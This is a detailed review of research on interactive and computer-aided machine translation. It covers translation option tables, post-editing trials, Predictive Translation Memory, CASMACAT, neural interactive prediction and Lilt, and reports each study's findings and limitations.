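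Clicking more options did not always produce better translations. L2c took 85 percent of the characters from options and saved 1.2 seconds a word, but the share of correct translations fell from 52 to 37 percent. L1d clicked on almost nothing and was no faster, yet the share rose from 38 to 59 percent. Perhaps L1d read the options and typed the good ones, in which case the log records the table's help as typing. Each translator's score is based on about 40 sentences, so judging a few sentences differently would change it noticeably.

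### Options against post-editing

Sturgeon and Lee (2015), in *Translation Quality and Effort*, directly compared translation options with post-editing. Their 24 participants were master's students in a translation department, native speakers of Mandarin who translated into English. They worked on United Nations documents and on *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, a classic Chinese novel. For post-editing, they received the output of Google Translate, which was then a statistical system. For the options, the researchers compiled phrase tables from dictionaries and earlier translations of similar text. The interface preselected the most frequent option for each phrase, and the student could keep, replace or remove it before editing the assembled sentence.

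Each session lasted 45 minutes, so the comparison concerns effort and quality, not speed. On the novel, students using options made about 26 clicks and 49 edits per 100 words, compared with 61 edits when post-editing. If a click takes less effort than an edit, options were probably easier. On the UN documents, they made 12 clicks and 36 edits with options but 27 edits when post-editing, because Google Translate had been trained on similar documents and its output was much better.

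The students rated one another's translations from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. The average ratings were close, with post-editing slightly ahead on the UN documents (4.25 against 4.06) and the two methods about equal on the novel. But ten students did better with options on both kinds of text, and eleven did better with post-editing on both. Only three did better with a different method on each. The first two groups clicked on options at similar rates, so a refusal to use options doesn't explain why some students did worse with them.

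This fits the results from Caitra, where five participants had more correct translations with options than with post-editing and the other five had fewer. But Koehn and Haddow tested each person on only one short block per condition, whereas Sturgeon and Lee found the same preference in two very different texts. A tool that lets each person choose the form of help may therefore do better than one that imposes the method that works best on average. That assumes people can tell which method suits them, and the Caitra questionnaire gives some reason to doubt it.

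### The option array in CASMACAT

CASMACAT, an EU-funded project that ran from 2011 to 2014, built the table into a fuller translation workbench, which also used statistical systems. The partners included Edinburgh and Celer Soluciones, the Madrid agency that had tested TransType2. *Final Report on Interactive Editing* (Koehn, Saint-Amand and Alabau, 2015) describes an "option array" with up to five translations for each word or phrase. More probable options appeared higher and had a lighter background. The array could include wordings missing from the word graph that the workbench used to complete sentences.

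In Caitra, the options for a long sentence could spread over several rows and push the end of the sentence off the screen. The new version put them in one wide table that the translator could slide sideways. The software also estimated which source word the translator would work on next and moved that part of the table to the centre.

A translator could build a whole sentence by clicking through the table, which Koehn and colleagues call "a form of puzzle solving". They expected translators to glance at the table more often than they clicked on it, mainly to find a word they knew but had not thought of. That made the table's value hard to measure, and they did not formally evaluate it. They suggested checking whether translators took fewer of the 30 to 60 second pauses in which they consult a dictionary, and whether the finished texts had a more varied vocabulary, but neither measure would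 show whether the chosen words were right.

One translator who used the array on a volunteer translation platform praised its clear layout but could not use it to replace a word in a sentence already written. The option always went to the end of the sentence, so the translator had to cut and paste it into position. Koehn and colleagues wrote that they had not anticipated this use, although participants in the 2009 experiment had already asked to insert options at the cursor.

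Neural tools have to generate alternatives without a phrase table. *IntelliCAT* (2021) presents a tool that suggests alternative translations for parts of a sentence, marks words that may be wrong and shows which source and target words correspond. In a test with nine participants, a task took an average of 688 seconds with plain post-editing and 556 seconds with all three features, or 19 percent less. The participants found the suggestions useful, but the test did not measure their effect separately from that of the other features.

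### Choosing among whole translations

It is now easy to generate several complete translations of a sentence, so a person can, in principle, compare them instead of assembling one from fragments. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2025) used this method in *A French Version of the OLDI Seed Corpus* to translate 6,193 English segments from Wikipedia into French. For each segment, the screen showed nine translations, four from neural systems and five from large language models, sorted by a quality estimation score. The editor picked one, which then appeared in a text box for correction.

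For 49 percent of the segments, at least one of the nine candidate translations needed no change. The language model DeepSeek-R1 supplied such a translation for 40 percent, so the other eight candidates added about nine percentage points. Someone who starts with the strongest system may therefore gain only modestly from seeing the rest. The two editors were native French speakers with very good English, but the paper does not describe them as professional translators. The project did not compare them with editors who saw a single translation, so it cannot show whether having a choice saved time or prevented errors.

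*Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) offers some evidence on whether people follow a ranking. It compares the scores shown on the screen with the finished text. DeepSeek-R1 came fifth in the average ranking by predicted quality, but its output was by far the closest to the editors' final text, at about 12 edits per 100 words against 26 for the next system. Marmonier and colleagues conclude that the editors frequently overrode the ranking. The editors had good reason to, because they had noticed that the score missed terminology errors and rewarded trivial features such as the type of apostrophe.

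But the screen also showed the name of each system, and DeepSeek-R1's handling of obscure terms consistently impressed the editors. They may have come to trust the name instead of the score. Comparing candidates with the finished text also favours the one the editor started from, although the editors borrowed wording from the others too. A trial that hid the names and shuffled the order could separate these influences.

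*Evaluative Judgement in Teaching AI-based Translation* (2026) covers 23 class projects in which students compared the output of several systems, most often ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepL. The students often selected a system other than the one with the best automatic score.

No controlled trial since 2025 appears to have compared showing professional translators several complete translations side by side with showing them only one. In *Towards Augmented Translation*, Escribe (2025) evaluated a related feature in the commercial tool Trados Studio, which produces alternative translations in response to prompts.

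The best recent evidence from professionals comes from *CHORUS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested a tool in which seven specialised assistants, all based on a large language model, suggest revisions to the same draft translation. Each deals with one aspect of quality, such as accuracy, terminology or style. Translators interviewed beforehand had complained that a chatbot tends to rewrite everything at once, so they could not tell what it had tried to fix and had to check the whole sentence again. Caitra divides a translation into phrases that the user can judge separately, while CHORUS divides the revision by type of problem. It also ranks the assistants and makes those that match the translator's recent edits more visible, but keeps the others available.

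Thirty licensed English–Chinese translators revised GPT-5.3 draft translations of sentences from literature, news, social media and speech, partly in CHORUS and partly with an ordinary chatbot. With CHORUS they took 33.8 percent less time, and their translations scored higher on two automatic measures of similarity to a reference translation, including BLEU, which rose from 34.9 to 38.0.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these gains come from the workflow as a whole. CHORUS stored the translator's corrections, as the TransType2 translators had wanted their system to do, whereas the researchers cleared the chatbot's history between trials. The translators also had to write their own requests to the chatbot. Participants said that the separate suggestions helped them catch problems they might have missed, but the researchers did not plant errors to test this.

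## The Stanford experiments: unaided translation, post-editing and interactive suggestions compared

Koehn and Haddow had found post-editing faster than translation options or predictions, but their ten participants were students and university staff. A group at Stanford University then ran two larger trials with professional translators. The 2013 trial compared post-editing with unaided translation, and the 2014 trial compared it with a new interactive tool. Both used statistical machine translation, so the speeds are out of date, but the trials remain useful because they measured how seeing a machine translation affects what the translator writes.

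Green, Heer and Manning (2015), in *Natural Language Translation at the Intersection of AI and HCI*, recount that a Georgetown University team resorted to post-editing in 1962 and found it more expensive and slightly slower than ordinary translation. Interactive systems did no better. At Brigham Young University, which began a project to translate Mormon texts in 1971, a 250-word document required about half an hour of interaction with the program, roughly what a translator needs for a first draft. In 1993 Kenneth Church and Eduard Hovy called post-editing an "extremely boring, tedious and unrewarding chore". They proposed a "superfast typewriter" that would complete the translator's words, an idea that influenced TransType.

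### Post-editing against unaided translation

Green, Heer and Manning (2013), in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, hired 48 freelance translators, 16 each for Arabic, French and German. All translated the same 27 English sentences from four Wikipedia articles. The passages on the 1896 Olympics and the Japanese flag were easy, and those on schizophrenia and the infinite monkey theorem were hard. Each translator did one easy and one hard passage unaided. For the other two, the text box already contained a suggestion from Google Translate, which they could submit, edit or delete. The researchers randomized which sentences came with suggestions and which condition came first, whereas the 2001 TransType trial had always put the unaided part first.

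The translators worked on their own computers. They could not see the whole document or return to a sentence they had submitted, and after three minutes without a keystroke the software submitted whatever was in the box. These restrictions made the timings easier to compare but removed the context and later revision that translators normally use to catch mistakes.

To judge quality, the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare two translations at a time. The workers saw the English sentence and a reference translation, then picked the better version or called a tie. Each sentence had 16 translations, which make 120 pairs. With three judgments per pair, the 27 sentences required 9,720 judgments per language, which the researchers combined into a ranking for each sentence.

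Post-editing was faster and produced better-ranked translations in all three languages. The evidence for higher quality was strong for Arabic and French (p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand trials) and weaker for German (p < 0.05). The analysis allowed for differences between translators and between sentences, which earlier studies often did not. But the paper focuses on statistical significance and gives no average saving in seconds. It also reports that six of the 16 German translators were faster, on average, without the suggestion.

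In the questionnaire, 69 percent of the translators chose post-editing as the faster method. 56 percent agreed that the suggestions were useful, and 15 percent disagreed. The researchers had not told the translators that the suggestions came from Google Translate, and one translator wrote that they were "far better than the ones of Google". A system's name may therefore influence translators' opinions of it, as DeepSeek-R1's name may have done in Marmonier and colleagues' French project.

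### How a displayed translation influences the translator

Green and colleagues also tested whether seeing the machine's suggestion primed translators to write something more like it. They needed the unaided translations to show how much resemblance to expect without the suggestion, since a post-edited sentence may resemble it simply because most people would translate the sentence that way.

The Stanford researchers used edit distance, a count of edits similar to the one in TER, to measure how closely a translation resembled the machine's. Suppose the machine translates the warning in the medicine leaflet as "You may take this medicine together with alcohol." A post-editor might insert "not", giving an edit distance of one word. Someone working unaided might write "Do not take this medicine with alcohol", which has an edit distance of three words because "You may" has become "Do not" and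 "together" has gone. Both translations are correct, but the post-editor's is closer to the machine's.

In the trial, post-edited translations were closer to the machine translation than unaided ones were in all three languages. The difference was so consistent across the 27 sentences that chance is not a realistic explanation. The translators still made many changes, and their final versions usually differed from both the suggestion and the unaided translations.

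The measure does not separate two possible causes. A translator may keep "together with alcohol" because the suggestion has kept other wordings from coming to mind, or may think of "with alcohol" and decide the change is not worth the effort. Only the first is priming in the strict sense. An experiment could isolate it by showing the suggestion briefly, hiding it, and having the translator start from an empty box. Neither cause makes the translation worse in itself, and the judges in this trial preferred the post-edited versions. The influence becomes harmful when the translator keeps a wrong wording, and the rankings did not count critical errors separately.

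The logs also showed that unaided translators usually paused to read, typed the translation, and paused again to revise, whereas during post-editing these phases ran together. Post-editors used the keyboard and mouse less, and they paused less often but for longer, so pauses made up more of the total time. Green and colleagues describe post-editing as "a more passive activity", at least in terms of what people do with their hands. Someone who sits still for ten seconds may be comparing every word with the source or barely reading. In the leaflet, the translator would have to find the missing "not" during such a pause.

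### Traces of the machine in post-edited text

Later research has found such traces in finished translations. Translations tend to be simpler and more standardised than texts written directly in the language, and they keep some features of the source language. *Post-editese* (2019) compares post-edited texts with human translations made from scratch and finds that post-editing strengthens all three tendencies. "Together with alcohol" is a small example of the third tendency, since it follows the German "zusammen mit Alkohol" word for word where an English writer might put only "with alcohol".

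How much post-editors change the machine's output depends heavily on the system and the target language. *DivEMT* (2022) covers six target languages and two neural systems, Google Translate and the weaker mBART-50. In every language, translators edited Google's output less than mBART-50's. With mBART-50, they made by far the most changes in Ukrainian and the fewest in Dutch and Italian, where they also left more sentences untouched. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) likewise finds that post-editors made fewer changes when the neural system was better.

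A low edit rate is therefore weak evidence of priming, because good translations need few corrections. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), professional translators corrected documents that mixed machine translations with human ones. From German into English, they changed only 37 of the 150 machine-translated segments and even fewer of the human ones. From German into French, they changed machine translations significantly more often than human ones. From German into Italian, they changed slightly more of the human ones, but the difference could be due to chance. The translators did not know which segments were which, so special trust in machines cannot explain why they left so many alone. They may have been reluctant to alter any acceptable draft.

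Large language models have further reduced the number of corrections needed. In Marmonier and colleagues' project, the final French text stayed close to DeepSeek-R1's version. There were no unaided translations of the same segments for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this closeness is due to the quality of the output and how much to its influence on the editors.

### An interface that revises its suggestion

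Several translators in the 2013 trial pasted the machine's sentence somewhere else and used only parts of it. Green and colleagues concluded that a tool should keep the full translation available without letting it interfere with typing. They applied this idea in Predictive Translation Memory, an interactive interface that Green, Wang and colleagues (2014) describe in *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation*.

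The screen shows the source document with a machine translation in grey under each sentence. As the translator types, their text appears in black and the rest of the grey sentence changes to fit it. Earlier interactive systems searched a stored word graph for the continuation, but this one runs the full search again after each change. A menu at the cursor offers up to four ways to continue. One key inserts the whole grey sentence, and a translator who presses it at the start is in effect post-editing.

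The menu offers grammatical units, such as "this medicine" or "with alcohol". The software finds them by analysing the grammar of the source sentence in advance. This is simpler than the method of Foster and colleagues, who calculated the expected benefit of each suggestion length. The translator can also bring a phrase from later in the grey sentence into the menu by typing its first letters, which helps when the two languages order words differently.

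Pointing at a source word opens another menu, with up to four translations of it. The interface also shades the source words that the translator's text already covers, so that untranslated ones stand out. If the shading worked perfectly, "nicht" would remain unshaded until the translator entered "not". But the software can only estimate which words correspond, and Green and colleagues found its raw estimates too unreliable to show without filtering. The shading could therefore help a translator notice an omission, but an unshaded word has not necessarily been left out.

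Green later co-founded Lilt, which sells interactive translation software. In *Predictive Translation Memory in the Wild*, Kovacs (2020) studied the method's use at Lilt.

### Slower work and a small gain in quality

For the 2014 trial, the researchers recruited 16 professional translators from French into English and 16 from English into German. Each translated about 3,000 words, slightly more than a normal day's work, in equal parts from software menus, a medical review of a drug, and informal news. They translated some sentences in the interactive mode and post-edited others in the same interface with the interactive aids switched off. The suggestions came from Phrasal, Stanford's statistical system. The researchers excluded one French–English and two English–German translators from the analysis because of a misunderstanding, skipped training and a technical fault.

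Six professional raters, three for each language pair, ranked the translations in groups of five. The researchers broke these rankings down into pairs and estimated the chance that a translation from each mode would win a comparison.

| Measure | French into English | English into German |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per sentence, post-editing | 46.0 | 51.8 |
| Seconds per sentence, interactive | 54.6 | 63.3 |
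| Chance of winning, post-editing | 47.2% | 47.4% |
| Chance of winning, interactive | 52.7% | 46.7% |
| Edits per 100 words, post-editing | 23.5 | 37.2 |
| Edits per 100 words, interactive | 24.1 | 39.6 |

The interactive mode was slower than post-editing, by 19 percent for translation into English and 22 percent into German. All the translators already knew post-editing, but the interactive mode was new to them. Many thought that with more practice they could have worked as fast in it as they did when post-editing. Green (2014), in *Mixed-initiative natural language translation*, reports a significant learning curve, but a one-day trial cannot show whether practice would have closed the gap.

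Interactive translation produced significantly better results than post-editing only from French into English, and the gain was small. The raters called 39 percent of the French–English pairs ties, and in the rest they preferred the interactive version about 51 percent of the time, before statistical adjustments. For German, the small difference in favour of post-editing was not significant. Although a third of the text was medical, the raters compared whole sentences and did not count critical errors, so the result does not show which mode would be safer for a drug leaflet.

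Still, this was the first trial to find that an interactive tool produced better translations than post-editing. It was also more careful than the Caitra comparison, because it used experienced translators and many more judgments. But for a publisher who pays by the hour, an advantage of a few percentage points may not justify a fifth more time.

### When overriding the machine helped

Green and colleagues also measured how much each translator had changed the machine's first version, then checked whether raters tended to prefer translations with more changes. Heavier editing went with lower quality from French into English but with higher quality from English into German (both p < 0.001).

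Green and colleagues attribute the contrast to the quality of the machine translation, which was good for French–English and poor for English–German. Rewriting a suggestion that is already good, such as "You may not take this medicine together with alcohol", gains little and may introduce a mistake. If the suggestion has the wrong meaning or bad word order, changing only a word or two will probably not fix it fully.

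Sentence difficulty alone cannot explain the pattern, because the raters compared translations of the same sentence, and every comparison except a tie had one winner and one loser. But the researchers did not assign translators to edit more or less, so those who edited heavily may have differed in skill or style. The two language pairs also had different translators and raters, and German grammar poses its own difficulties. Varying the quality of the machine translation within one language pair would have been a stronger test.

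The finding is still a reason not to measure careful oversight by the number of overrides, because that number doesn't show whether translators changed the right sentences. An agency that rewarded its translators for changing more of the machine's text might have improved the German but made the English worse, and rewarding them for changing less might have done the opposite.

### Corrections as training data

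The translators who tested TransType2 had complained that it repeated mistakes they had already corrected. The system in the Stanford trial did not learn during the sessions either, but the researchers used the translators' corrections to retune it afterwards.

A statistical system such as Phrasal gives every candidate translation a score:

score = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + …

Each f measures one feature of the candidate, such as how natural its word sequence is or how well its phrases match the source, and each w is the weight of that feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that candidate A scores 6 for naturalness and 3 for matching the source, while candidate B scores 4 for each. With both weights at 1, A wins 9 to 8. If retuning raises the second weight to 3, B wins 16 to 15, even though the phrases available to the system haven't changed.

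Green and colleagues adjusted the weights so that the system favoured candidates closer to the translators' final versions. They used the first three sentences on each screen for retuning and the last two for testing. The measure was HTER, so lower figures are better. For English–German, the results were:

| Source of the corrections | HTER before | After adjusting the weights | After also adding features from the logs |
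|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive work | 44.05 | 43.99 | 42.35 |
| Post-editing | 41.05 | 40.34 | Not tested |

Interactive corrections lowered HTER by 1.70 points at best, compared with 0.71 for post-editing. Green and colleagues conclude that interactive work produces better training data. But adjusting the weights alone lowered HTER by only 0.06 points with the interactive corrections, far less than with the post-edited ones. Nearly all of the 1.70-point drop came from the added features, which recorded, for example, which source word produced which word in the translation and which words translators put next to an unfamiliar name, such as the cancer drug Tarceva.

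The researchers took these features from the interactive logs and had no equivalent for the post-edited sentences. They acknowledge that a word-matching program could have supplied most of these features. The test sentences for the two modes also came from different sets of corrections. So the experiment shows that a detailed record of the translator's work can improve the system, but not that interactive corrections are better than post-edited ones. With French–English interactive data, adjusting the weights alone lowered HTER from 28.28 to 26.96, and adding the extra features lowered it to 26.40.

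Retuning changed, for example, the system's translation of the French phrase "une ligne de chimiothérapie antérieure", which refers to an earlier course of cancer treatment, from "previous chemotherapy line" to "one line of chemotherapy before". Two of the seven human versions used that exact wording, and six used the medical expression "line of chemotherapy". The standard automatic metrics would still have scored the original output higher, because the separate reference translation had "previous chemotherapy treatment". The corrections gave the system information about usage that a single reference did not contain.

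Retuning took about six minutes for the whole set, fast enough to do while a translator worked. In their 2015 article, Green and colleagues say that the interactive data were better for adapting the system to each user's style. The experiment did not test this, since it combined corrections from several translators. Green and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Michael Denkowski and colleagues, in which a system that had learned from post-editing produced suggestions that translators rated more highly and edited less than the original system's.

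Learning from corrections is risky when the machine's suggestions have influenced the translators who correct it. The system treats whatever a translator leaves unchanged as approved. If the translator of the leaflet overlooks the missing "not", "You may take this medicine" enters both the training data and the translation memory. Even harmless machine phrasing can become more common this way, because translators keep it and the system becomes more likely to suggest it again.

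### Do editable suggestions keep people in control?

Jeffrey Heer, who worked on both trials, used the interface as one of three case studies in *Agency plus Automation* (2019). He argues there that the long-standing focus on full automation neglects systems that enrich people's intellectual work instead of replacing it. Heer wants software to offer help on its own initiative while promoting "human control and skillful action". He proposes doing this through a shared representation, a description of the task that both the person and the software can produce and change.

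*Agency + Automation* (Heer, 2018), a set of slides on the same argument, illustrates this with Data Wrangler, a tool for cleaning up tables. The user highlights part of a table, and the software proposes operations in a small language designed for the purpose. The user previews the results, then picks an operation or adjusts it. Translation needs no special language because the text itself is the shared representation. The software suggests words, the translator changes them, and the software uses the changed text to make its next suggestion.

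Both the interactive interface and post-editing give translators the means of control, since the machine's sentence is editable text and they can replace any word at any time. A representation shared by translator and machine therefore cannot by itself explain a difference between the two modes. Only the interactive tool responds immediately to each change.

The results give this addition limited support. Quality rose for only one of the two language pairs, which Heer does not mention in slides crediting the tool with higher-quality translations. Translations made in the interactive mode also differed slightly more from the machine's first version, by 0.6 edits per 100 words in English and 2.4 in German. That could mean that translators were more independent, but the software revised its suggestions as they typed, so some of the different wording may have come from a later suggestion. The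 trial also had no unaided translations, so it cannot show how strongly the interactive suggestions influenced people.

According to Heer, the translators entered over 99 percent of the characters through the interactive aids, whereas users of the original TransType had typed most of the text themselves. The figure shows that the translators found the aids convenient, but not who decided on the wording. The log looks the same whether a translator thought of a phrase before selecting it from the menu or selected it without considering anything else.

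Some translators felt that the suggestions affected their thinking. One described being "less susceptible to be creative", and another said the machine translation interfered with the translator's own process "by putting words in [my] head". Similarly, a user of Voyager, a tool from Heer's group that recommends charts, said the suggestions were so good that "I start thinking less". Heer lists loss of critical engagement as a danger of automation, and the choice between agency and passive acceptance as a question for future research. But he also warns that leaving everything to the user lets in people's biases and mistakes, which fits the finding that heavy editing went with worse translations from French.

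The timing of suggestions may matter as much as the ability to edit them. Data Wrangler's users welcomed suggestions that responded to something they had done, but often ignored unprompted help because they preferred to keep the initiative. Predictive Translation Memory shows a complete grey sentence before the translator has typed a word, so it can influence the translation from the start. A version that waited for the translator's first few words would have less influence on the sentence's structure, but its good suggestions would also save less time.

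## Later trials of interactive suggestions, from CASMACAT to neural systems

In the 2014 Stanford trial, translators were about a fifth slower with interactive suggestions than when post-editing. More practice or a better system than the statistical one might have made up the difference in speed. Later trials tested both possibilities, first in the CASMACAT workbench and then with neural systems.

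### CASMACAT: a penalty of about 5 percent

In June 2013, nine freelance translators for the Madrid agency Celer Soluciones translated English news articles into Spanish in CASMACAT. They had 23 years of experience on average and were used to post-editing. In *Interactive Translation Prediction vs. Conventional Post-editing in Practice* (2014), Sanchis-Trilles, Alabau and colleagues compared plain post-editing with a basic and an advanced interactive mode. All three used the same statistical system.

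The advanced interactive mode added features that translators could switch on or off. One coloured doubtful words red or orange, and another showed the suggestion only as far as the first doubtful word. Translators could also scroll the mouse wheel over a word to see an alternative, or set a replacement that the software applied to all later suggestions.

| Measure | Post-editing | Basic interactive | Advanced interactive |
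|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per segment, leaving out pauses of 200 seconds or more | 73.0 | 77.0 | 92.4 |
| Seconds per segment, leaving out pauses of more than 5 seconds | 21.7 | 27.0 | 29.6 |
| Share of eye fixations on the source text | 33.3% | 26.0% | 26.5% |
| Words that reviewers changed afterwards | 9.3% | 10.7% | 10.1% |

The translators did two thirds of the texts at home and sometimes left a segment open for hours, so the researchers had to exclude long pauses. When they excluded pauses longer than 200 seconds, the basic interactive mode was 5 percent slower than post-editing and the advanced mode was 27 percent slower. When they excluded pauses longer than five seconds, which leaves mostly typing, the basic mode was 24 percent slower. The 200-second limit is the better guide to how much the interactive mode slows translators, because they also read and think during pauses.

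The basic mode saved keystrokes, with about 124 per segment compared with 131, but as in TransType2, fewer keystrokes did not reliably mean less time. A few sessions of practice did not close the gap in speed. The translators worked faster in their later sessions at home than in their first sessions in the office, but the time per segment fell by about 24 percent in both modes.

Eye tracking in the office sessions showed that translators looked at the source text 20 percent less often with basic interactive suggestions than when post-editing. They looked more often at their own text, where the words kept changing. They may therefore have checked their translations less carefully, but this would need to be tested.

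Reviewers changed slightly more words in translations produced interactively, although Sanchis-Trilles and colleagues considered the quality practically the same. The number of changes varied much more between reviewers than between modes. The most active reviewer made more than twice as many changes as the least active, so the count partly reflects the reviewers' taste.

After the basic mode, seven of the nine translators said they would have preferred to work without interactivity. Only two said so after the advanced mode, although it was the slowest of the three modes. The translators may have liked being able to choose its features. This would fit an earlier survey, reported in *Fostering human-centered, augmented machine translation* (Briva-Iglesias, 2024), in which 16 translators gave their highest rating to a version that limited the length of suggestions and said it helped them stay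 in control.

### Six weeks of practice and a system that learns

The CASMACAT team next tested whether longer practice would help, again with a statistical system. According to Briva-Iglesias, five professional translators spent six weeks translating 24 English news articles of about 1,000 words into Spanish, alternating between interactive translation and post-editing. They became substantially faster in the interactive mode, while their post-editing speed did not change significantly.

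Interactive translation was still slower than post-editing after six weeks. By extending the trend lines, the researchers estimated that it would become faster between weeks nine and ten. That assumes steady improvement, whereas people usually improve more slowly as they approach their limit. The interactive times also got worse in week six, when the translators returned to the office and had some harder texts. Using only the weeks at home, the researchers estimated that interactive translation would have become faster in week six. Four of the five translators still preferred post-editing at the end. One explained that the interactive mode "demands a controlled typing speed", which is difficult for an experienced touch typist.

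The team then added live adaptation, in which the system learns from each segment as soon as the translator confirms it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system translates "Arzneimittel" as "medicine" with a probability of 60 percent and as "medicinal product" with a probability of 30 percent. The translator of the leaflet changes "medicine" to "medicinal product" and confirms the segment. A simple adaptive system might now give 70 percent of the weight to its general estimates and 30 percent to the current document, where "medicinal product" has been right every time so far:

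- "medicine": 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.42
- "medicinal product": 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.51

In the next sentence, the system suggests "medicinal product". A neural system can do something similar by adjusting its network slightly after each segment. This addresses the main complaint of the TransType2 translators.

Seven professionals tried the adaptive version on two medical texts of about 4,500 words each. Average deletions fell from 71 with ordinary post-editing to 37, and insertions fell from 80 to 69. Total time did not differ significantly. The interactive mode was faster only when the researchers excluded the time translators spent outside the workbench, much of it looking up terms online. Briva-Iglesias objects that looking up terms is part of translating, so if the interactive mode led to more of it, that time should count. Also, only the interactive mode learned from corrections,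 so the drop in keystrokes may be due to the learning and not to the interactivity.

A separate CASMACAT study from 2016, which Briva-Iglesias also reviews, had 16 professionals translate two short clinical texts from English into Brazilian Portuguese. It too found no significant difference in total time. In the interactive mode, the translators' eyes stopped more often but for less time. The researchers interpreted this as lower mental effort, although text that keeps changing might also cause this pattern.

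### How a neural system continues a typed beginning

A neural system does not need the stored word graph that TransType2 and CASMACAT searched. It normally produces a translation one word at a time, feeding each chosen word back into the network before it picks the next. In interactive translation, the software feeds in the translator's words instead, and the network starts choosing after the last of them. If s is the source sentence, p the text typed so far and c₁, c₂ and so on the words of the continuation, then

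Pr(c | s, p) = Pr(c₁ | s, p) × Pr(c₂ | s, p, c₁) × …

In the earlier example, the graph had no route containing "have", so the software might follow "what have you" with "say". The neural network takes "have" as part of its input and has learned from many sentences what tends to follow "have you", so it might give "said" a probability of 80 percent and "say" only 1 percent (again, the numbers are invented).

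*Neural Interactive Translation Prediction* (Knowles and Koehn, 2016) compared the neural and graph methods using systems that translated equally well. The neural method predicted 61.6 percent of words correctly and the graph method 43.3 percent. Knowles and Koehn attribute the difference mainly to better recovery from errors. Neural suggestions are therefore most useful just after the translator has overridden one, when the older systems were weakest. The drawback is that the network can continue just as smoothly from a translator's mistake.

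A suggestion also has to arrive before the translator types past it, and a fast typist types another letter or two in half a second. Green's company, Lilt, reduces the number of calculations by requesting a new suggestion only when the translator departs from the current one. In 2020, according to Kovacs, it answered 90 percent of requests in less than half a second.

Kovacs also examined how Lilt's translators used these suggestions in August and September 2020, leaving out segments that came from a translation memory. Delays affected only about 8 percent of the text they entered. Lilt had no suggestion for another 20 percent because the translator was working in the middle of a sentence. For 27 percent of the text, an up-to-date suggestion was available but differed from what the translator typed, and for 46 percent it matched. Translators accepted matching suggestions by pressing a key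 83 percent of the time.

Users worked with the tool in very different ways. In 41 percent of segments, they accepted no suggestion at all, and in 40 percent they accepted single words but never the whole remaining sentence. In 10 percent, they started with the full suggestion and edited it, as in post-editing. In another 7 percent, they accepted the full suggestion unchanged, but the log does not show whether those sentences were correct. Most users never post-edited, while 17 percent did so for more than half of their segments. Averages for the "interactive mode" can therefore combine people who work quite differently.

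### Trials with neural suggestions

In 2019, Rebecca Knowles, Marina Sanchez-Torron and Philipp Koehn published the first user study of neural interactive translation. They added a neural system to CASMACAT and recruited eight professionals to translate eight news texts from English into Spanish. The trade publication Slator reports that the interactive mode did better than post-editing on 8 of their 11 measures of time, effort and quality. In a 2017 thesis on neural suggestions in the same workbench, Sanchez-Torron had reported an average speed gain of only 2 percent.

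The researchers could not tell whether the translators improved with practice, and they lost 17 percent of their data to technical faults and a participant who did not follow the instructions. Fluency problems were more than twice as frequent in the interactive translations. The researchers thought this was partly because CASMACAT had no automatic grammar correction. One or two participants worried that "the voice of the translator is lost" and that such a fast, convenient tool could make people overconfident and lead to mistakes.

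In another 2019 study, Joke Daems and Lieve Macken tested Lilt before and after it switched from a statistical to a neural system. Four freelancers translated 20 segments of medical text from English into Dutch with each version. In a sample of 60 segments of raw output, the neural system made 55 errors and the statistical one 78, yet Briva-Iglesias reports that translation times were similar. The two groups consisted of different people, some with only a few months' experience, and only the neural system had received extra medical training data. With so few people and segments, the study could easily have missed a real gain in speed. It also had no post-editing condition, so it could not measure the interactive penalty.

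Briva-Iglesias, Sharon O'Brien and Benjamin Cowan made that comparison with Lilt's neural system in a 2023 study. Fifteen professionals translated four English contracts into Spanish over two days, with two contracts in each mode. All had post-edited before, but none had used interactive suggestions. They rated their experience of the interactive mode significantly higher. They also worked slightly faster in it on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Translation quality did not differ significantly between the modes.

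*Human-centered, augmented machine translation* (Briva-Iglesias, 2025) describes a longer follow-up study with 11 translators, six of them from the first experiment. They again worked on English contracts in Lilt, in 45-minute sessions over ten working days. They used the interactive mode every day and also post-edited on days one, six and ten. On those three days they averaged 1,579 words an hour with interactive suggestions, 16 percent more than the 1,359 they averaged when post-editing. Their interactive speed rose from 1,317 words an hour in the first session to nearly 1,800 in the last, while their post-editing speed stayed flat.

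This is the best evidence that the penalty can disappear. In the first session, the interactive mode was no faster than post-editing, so the advantage seems to have come with practice. It took two weeks instead of the nine or ten that the CASMACAT team had predicted. Both modes used the same interface, which matters because *QE4PE* (2025), a study of error highlights, lists familiarity with the interface among the factors that affect post-editing speed.

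However, the translators had ten interactive sessions and only three for post-editing. Budget limits prevented an equal split, and Briva-Iglesias reasoned that the participants already knew how to post-edit. They also had only one to four years of professional experience. In the six-week CASMACAT study, the translator with one year of experience liked the interactive features, but the one with 27 years did not. The six who returned from the first experiment may have been those who had enjoyed it. The result may not hold for older translators, other languages or texts less repetitive than contracts.

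No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared typed completions with post-editing when a large language model supplies the text. The 2025 article uses data from before March 2024, and the 2026 CHORUS trial compared two ways of asking a language model for revisions. Better drafts could reduce the advantage of interactive translation, because in either mode a translator can accept a sentence that needs no correction with a single key and spends time only on reading it.

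### Intellingo: showing where a suggestion comes from

The research tool Intellingo gives translators more information about suggestions, rather than changing when they appear. It combines a statistical translation system, a translation memory and a list of terms. For each word or phrase, it lists alternatives, with icons and counts that show how often each one occurs in each source. It also highlights the same wording in earlier translations, so the translator can see it in context.

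In *Intellingo*, Coppers, Van den Bergh and colleagues (2018) tested the information shown with suggestions on 26 professionals, who translated sentences from a medicine leaflet from English into Dutch. Each translated 15 sentences with this information and 15 without it, and the suggestions were identical in both conditions. The average time per sentence was 72.5 seconds with the information and 71.3 without. The median usability score was 67.5 out of 100 with it and 60 without. Neither difference was significant.

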